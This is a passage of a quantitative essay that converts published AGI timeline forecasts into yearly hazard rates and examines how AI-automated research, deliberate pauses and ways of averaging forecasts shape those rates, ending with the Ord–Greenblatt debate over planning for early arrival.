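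The companies' own measures show more clearly that AI is doing more of the work than that research is moving faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from engineers writing their own code in 2021 to AI agents writing and editing whole files by 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report from it that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but that need not mean eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research is more informative because it concerns research taste. Its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is strong evidence that the company finds AI coding worth paying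 for, but computing power is an input to research, and the results could lag far behind.

Even a loop below the threshold would raise the hazard. At 9% against 15%, each improvement produces a further improvement about three-fifths as large, and the series adds up to about 2.5 times the original gain. As a rough illustration, if the hazard in the worked example is unchanged to the end of 2030 and the later 1.0% becomes 2.5%, the chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 24% to 33%, and the chance by 2100 rises from 57% to 84%.

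That calculation assumes the loop stays as strong as it is now, but the loop could weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by a factor of 1.8, and it can never fall by more than a factor of two, however cheap that process becomes. The paper predicts "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to check and progress is then limited by the rest.

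AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming better at most other work. This is perhaps the most serious objection for AGI, which must handle virtually any cognitive task. In 2025, Patel doubted that AGI was close mainly because AI systems did not learn on the job as employees do, and faster progress on benchmarks might not solve that problem. Kokotajlo would reply that learning on the job is a research problem, so automated researchers would solve it sooner. The answer depends on whether that research can rely on experiments that are quick to check, as programming and mathematics can, or needs months of experience in real workplaces.

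The possibility of automated research can make the hazard fall more steeply, in line with Patel's prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI research becomes self-sustaining at the start of 2029, with a hazard of 30% a year from then on, and an 80% chance that it never does and growth in computing power slows as in the worked example. The forecaster's hazard is 4.6% in 2028 and jumps to 9.7% at the start of 2029. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2033, the probability of the self-sustaining case has dropped from 20% to 8%, and the hazard is 3.2%. By 2040 it is 1.3%. Including the self-sustaining case raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 24% to 38%, and most of the increase comes before 2033.

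### Deliberate pauses

Governments or companies could also slow the growth of inputs on purpose. 80,000 Hours names regulation as the biggest reason, besides AI's own limitations, that progress might be slower than it expects, and it assumes no major pause in its main scenarios.

How a pause affects the hazard depends on what happens when it ends. The next table applies the worked example to a pause in which no developer increases its computing power in 2028 or 2029.

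| After the pause | AGI by 2031 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 17% | 24% | 57% |
| Fivefold growth resumes for three years, then 1.4x | 9% | 22% | 57% |
| Growth resumes at 1.4x | 5% | 13% | 52% |

A pause that delays fast growth halves the chance of AGI by 2031 but barely changes the chance by 2040. If the pause instead ends fast growth for good, perhaps because investors leave, it has a lasting effect on the chance of AGI in the 2030s.

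The pause could also postpone the hazard instead of reducing it. If factories kept making chips through 2028 and 2029 and developers used all of them in 2030, three years of growth would occur in that year, and the chance of AGI in 2030 alone would be 13%. The cumulative chance by 2031 would be 17%, the same as with no pause. Anyone designing a pause to lower the total hazard therefore has to decide what happens to the chips made during it.

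During a halt in large training runs, researchers could still improve algorithms on smaller computers, so a model that counts researcher-years would show a smaller drop in the hazard than one that counts computing power. If only some companies paused, the others' training runs would continue to grow, and the size of the world's largest run might increase as fast as before.

Pauses are also a reason to prefer counting inputs when learning from failure. Suppose a treaty stopped all work on advanced AI from 2030 to 2050. A forecaster using the time-invariant rule with a clock started in 1956 would count those 20 years as failures and lower the estimated hazard from 1.35% to 1.06% a year, although nobody had been trying. A forecaster counting computing power or researcher-years would keep the hazard per unit of input at its 2030 level and expect the yearly hazard to recover as soon as work resumed.

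## The hazards implied by published forecasts

Forecasters rarely publish a hazard. They usually give a median year, a range of years, or probabilities for a few dates. Any two such points determine the average hazard between them. If the survival probability is S₁ at one date and S₂ at a later one, then

average hazard = ln(S₁/S₂) / (years between the two dates)

This follows from S = exp(−H), because ln(S₁/S₂) is the cumulative hazard that builds up between the dates.

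In March 2026, Ord put the median arrival date of transformative AI at 2038 and the middle 80% of his probability between 3 and 100 years away. His survival probability is therefore 90% in 2029, 50% in 2038 and 10% in 2126. The average hazard is ln(1/0.9)/3, or 3.5% a year, for the first three years. It is 6.5% a year for the next nine years and 1.8% for the 88 after that.

Ord's forecast implies a hazard that rises and then falls. He also gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, which splits his middle period into two years with a hazard of 5.9% followed by seven at 6.7%, so the rise is gradual. The fall is harder to date because he gives no probability for any year between 2038 and 2126. If his hazard stayed at 5% for the ten years after 2038, it would have to average 1.4% from then until 2126.

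### Forecasts with a fast period that ends

Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be able to match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the term that ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. These probabilities imply hazards of about 12%, 17% and 11% a year for the three terms.

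Ord puts the most likely year in this distribution at 2028 and the median in 2030. The hazard is still rising in 2028 because the density has peaked while the survival probability keeps falling. With a median in 2030, the hazard must average at least 19% from January 2029 until the median, and less than 15% from the median to January 2033.

It is less clear how far Kokotajlo's hazard falls after that. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, he gave 9% to AGI by the end of 2026 and 6% to no AGI "even in 2050". Starting from the 24% that remains in January 2037, a 6% chance of no AGI by the end of 2050 implies a hazard of 10% a year, which is barely a fall. Ord puts the 90th percentile of Kokotajlo's distribution after 2050, which implies a hazard of less than 7% a year. A difference of a few percentage points in the tail can therefore determine whether a forecast's hazard falls substantially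 or only slightly.

These figures are already somewhat out of date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and his colleague Eli Lifland's medians for this milestone about 1.5 years earlier, mainly because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, and clarified that they assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A hazard calculated from the August forecasts is therefore too high for anyone who thinks government restrictions are likely to slow progress.

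The group also forecasts the first milestone in its model, an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers. This would come before AGI, but its hazard has a similar shape. In December, Lifland put the 10%, 50% and 90% points at mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, which implies a hazard of about 7% a year until mid-2027, 12% a year from then until mid-2032, and 3% a year from then until 2085. Much of the late drop comes from a correction for possible mistakes in the model. The model alone, with his parameters, had a median in late 2030 and a 90% point in 2062, which implies about 5% a year between those dates.

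Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, made a similar correction in August. He thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. His figures imply a hazard of 27% a year until January 2030 and 14% a year over the next five years, compared with 35% and 22% under the model's figures.

### Forecasts without a visible hump

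The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's expert panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050. AI counts as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

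Multiplying the two medians, 50% and 80%, gives a 40% probability of arrival by 2050, so the survival probability is 60% in 2050 and 20% in 2100. The hazard is about 2.2% a year both before and after 2050. The median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other, so the median of the experts' own probabilities for 2050 could differ from 40%.

A forecast for only one date between now and 2100 also cannot rule out a hump in the hazard. A hazard of 3.5% a year for the first ten years and 1.2% a year from then to 2050 would give the same 40% chance by 2050. Under this hazard, if AGI had not arrived by 2027, the chance of its arriving by 2040 would be 31% instead of 24%.

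The panel may also underestimate near-term progress. Its median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent results that the median expert substantially underestimates progress on such tests. An expert who underestimates progress on benchmarks may also set the hazard for AGI too low, though it is unclear by how much.

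In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These probabilities imply a nearly constant hazard of 5.8% a year from 2027 to 2034 and 6.3% a year from 2034 to 2045. The hazard doesn't dip even though he lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 as a reason AGI might come later. He attributes his probability for dates after 2045 mostly to the chance that he is fundamentally wrong about everything. That would eventually lower his hazard, but he gives no later date from which to calculate the decline.

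Alexander's hazard would be lower at first if he were forecasting an event defined by its effects, as Ord does, because he gives only even odds that AI will do half of knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI system by late July 2026. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test against suspicious judges and assemble a complicated model car. The median forecast was October 2032, which implies an average hazard of 11% a year until then. The median alone is not enough to determine whether the hazard rises and then falls.

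Some polls cannot provide a hazard because they only record each respondent's best guess. Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 when AGI would exist. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that it already does, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Treating these shares as probabilities would give a hazard of 19% a year for the first two years. But if all 103 researchers held the same broad distribution with a median four years away, they might all choose "three to five years", and the same calculation would give a hazard of zero for the first two years and certain arrival in the next three.

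### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues, asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The latest answers date from December 2024 and were published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. The implied average hazard up to the median year therefore rose from 1.5% a year to 1.9%, 2.9% and then 3.9%.

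If the respondents had kept a constant hazard of 1.5%, the median would have moved one year later each year, reaching 2069 by 2024. Instead, the survey's median moved 19 years earlier.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an older pattern, based on limited data, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. This may not be a bias, because a forecaster with a known constant hazard of 2.8% to 4.6% a year would do the same. But if that hazard had applied since 1956, there would have been only a 4% to 14% chance of no AGI before 2027, which makes it harder to defend.

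The wording of the question also has a large effect. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, which implies a hazard of 0.9% a year instead of 3.9%. The two answers are inconsistent, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Wording alone changes the hazard fourfold, which is more than the difference between the first version of the question and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

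The sample has weaknesses too. AI Impacts received responses from about 10% of the researchers it invited, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had contacted by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it drew on.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a 10% chance of machines that outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, based on their 2023 survey. These figures imply a hazard of about 3% a year both before and after 2027. This nearly constant rate comes from combining many individual forecasts, using a method that limits the shape each forecast can take.

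As Tom Adamczewski explains in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the surveys' original authors fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its density is proportional to

t^(a−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where a sets the shape and θ the time scale. The hazard falls towards 1/θ if a is below 1, equals 1/θ throughout if a is 1, and rises towards 1/θ if a is above 1. With a equal to 3, the gamma distribution is the same as the earlier model in which researchers complete three steps in order.

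The hazard of a gamma distribution can only rise, fall or stay constant, so it cannot have a hump. If a respondent gave Ord's dates, his median would be 4 times as far away as his 10% point, and his 90% point would be 8.3 times as far away as his median. With a constant hazard, these ratios are 6.6 and 3.3. A rising gamma hazard makes both ratios smaller, and a falling one makes both larger. Since Ord's first ratio is smaller than 6.6 and his second is larger than 3.3, no gamma curve fits all three dates. Fitting one to this respondent's answer would remove any temporary period of high hazard before the answer was averaged with the others.

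Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's answers. These curves can preserve a hump, but only roughly, because each person's answers cover only a few dates.

The table lists the main forecasts of AGI-like events. When a forecast has more than one hazard, the hazards appear from the earliest period to the latest.

| Forecast | Event | Points | Average hazard per year |
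|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, reported in March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033, 76% by January 2037 | 12%, 17%, 11% |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% in 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% in 100 years | 3.5%, 6.5%, 1.8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 40% by 2050, 80% by 2100 | 2.2%, 2.2% |
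| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | 5.8%, 6.3% (from 2027) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 50% by October 2032 | 11% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 | 3.9% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | All occupations automatable | 50% by 2098 | 0.9% |

### Height and shape in the 2030s

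Two forecasts can differ about the 2030s because one has a higher hazard at every date, or because their total hazards are similar but distributed differently over time. The next table compares three of the forecasts, assuming no AGI by the start of 2027 and a constant hazard between the published points. Kokotajlo's figures are rougher than the others because his median and tail are uncertain.

| Forecast | Before 2030 | 2030s | 2040 or later | Chance in the 2030s, if none before 2030 |
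|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 35% | 44% | 21% | 68% |
| Ord | 12% | 38% | 50% | 43% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 6% | 18% | 76% | 19% |

Ord and the panel forecast similar chances by 2100, 83% and 80%. Their cumulative hazards from 2027 to 2100 are 1.8 and 1.6. By 2040, however, Ord's chance is 50% and the panel's is 24%. If the panel kept its total hazard but spread it over time as Ord does, its chance by 2040 would be 46%. The difference in timing therefore accounts for about 22 of the 26 percentage points between them, and the difference in total hazard accounts for the other 4.

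Kokotajlo's forecast differs from Ord's mainly in having a higher hazard. Multiplying Ord's hazard by 2.2 at every date gives Kokotajlo's 79% chance by 2040. The two hazards also differ in shape, mainly before 2030, when the multiplied version of Ord's forecast gives a 25% chance and Kokotajlo's gives about 35%.

This comparison treats three different events as the same. The panel's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panel members have to agree that it does. That stricter condition may explain some of the apparent disagreement about the hazard. Such an effect can be large. With a constant hazard, the two AI Impacts questions give chances by 2040 of about 40% and 12%, although both come from the same survey.

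### How averaging creates a hump

Patel predicts that the chance of AGI will fall sharply after this decade because rapid growth in computing power will end. A forecaster who doesn't expect such a slowdown can still have a hazard rate that rises and then falls, because averaging over models that disagree can produce that shape.

Suppose a forecaster in 2027 gives equal weight to two models. In the fast one, researchers still need to complete three steps in order, each at a rate of 50% a year. In the slow one, the hazard is 1% a year forever. The hazard never falls in either model, but the hazard in the combined forecast eventually does, because the slow model gains weight as years pass without transformative AI.

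| Start of year | Fast model | Slow model | Weight on the fast model | Forecaster's hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 2030 | 16% | 1% | 45% | 7.6% |
| 2033 | 26% | 1% | 31% | 8.9% |
| 2040 | 37% | 1% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 2050 | 42% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The forecaster's hazard rises at first because the fast model's hazard rises. It falls later because each year without AGI shifts weight to the slow model. If both models had constant hazards, the forecaster's hazard would only fall, as in the earlier example with rates of 1% and 3%.

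The humps in the published hazard rates probably come from both slowing growth in inputs, such as computing power, and uncertainty about which assumptions are right. The AI Futures Project's model slows the growth of computing power and staff, and it also averages over many settings of uncertain parameters. Kokotajlo then widened the distribution in both directions. Ord expects the growth of computing power to slow. He also thinks that if very powerful AI has not arrived by the early or mid-2030s, that could be a sign that it needs new ideas, and he would then move towards models in which AGI is far away.

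A forecast's hazard can rise and then fall for different reasons. If it falls because of a physical slowdown, data on chip factories can show the slowdown coming. If it falls because the forecast averages over several models, there is no such early sign, and the hump disappears once the forecaster becomes confident in one model.

The method used to average forecasts also changes the implied hazard. Suppose three people hold constant hazards of 0.5%, 4% and 20% a year. Taking the mean of their probabilities, as AI Impacts originally did across respondents, gives a 46% chance of arrival by 2040 and 75% by 2100, with a hazard that starts at 8.2% and falls to about 0.8% by 2100. Adamczewski chose the median instead, partly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability at each date or the middle date at each probability. In this example the median follows the person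 with 4% throughout, so the hazard stays constant and the chance of arrival is 41% by 2040 and 95% by 2100.

### Broad timelines and the case for focusing on early arrival

Ord thinks people should hold broad timelines instead of arguing over whether they are short or long. One reason he gives is that the experts who disagree are smart and well informed, so a narrow forecast would require great confidence that most of them are wrong. Another is that many of these experts are very uncertain, including Kokotajlo, whose 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord suggests that a simple mixture of the forecasts made in 2023 by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a fairly good starting point.

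He is mainly concerned with planning. He wants governments to do more to prepare for AI that arrives soon, when the world is least ready. He also wants people to take on projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or building an organisation. With a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If transformative AI arrives as late as 2035, the leading companies and the geopolitical order could be different and public feeling about AI much stronger, so he would not tailor every plan to the people now in power.

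Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he agreed with much of this but that most people should still focus on early arrival. He thinks work on it has more influence, because fewer people do such work now than will later and because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. He also considers early arrival more dangerous. Finally, he expects work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if timelines turn out long than work aimed at long timelines would be if they turn out short.

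His forecast is also faster. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. This implies a hazard of about 12% a year for the first 2.5 years and 16% a year for the next 2.5, similar to Kokotajlo's. A five-year project that has to finish before full automation would lose half its expected value. Full automation of AI research may come before transformative AI in Ord's sense, so the two forecasts are not directly comparable.

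The hazard explains only part of their disagreement. Replacing Ord's 80% with Greenblatt's 50% divides the value of a five-year project by 1.6, but Ord points out that the best long projects can be 10 or 100 times as good as the alternatives. Greenblatt's general case for early work therefore also depends on his claims about influence, and someone with an exceptional five-year opportunity could accept his hazards and still pursue it. His claim that early work transfers well is harder to test. Methods for detecting deception in AI systems clearly would transfer, but plans that depend on today's companies or politicians might not.

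The shape of the hazard also affects when long projects are worth starting. Under Ord's forecast, a five-year project begun in 2031 has a 28% chance of finishing too late, but one begun in 2039 has about a 9% chance, if his late hazard is constant. Under the panel's flat hazard, the chance is about 10% in both cases.
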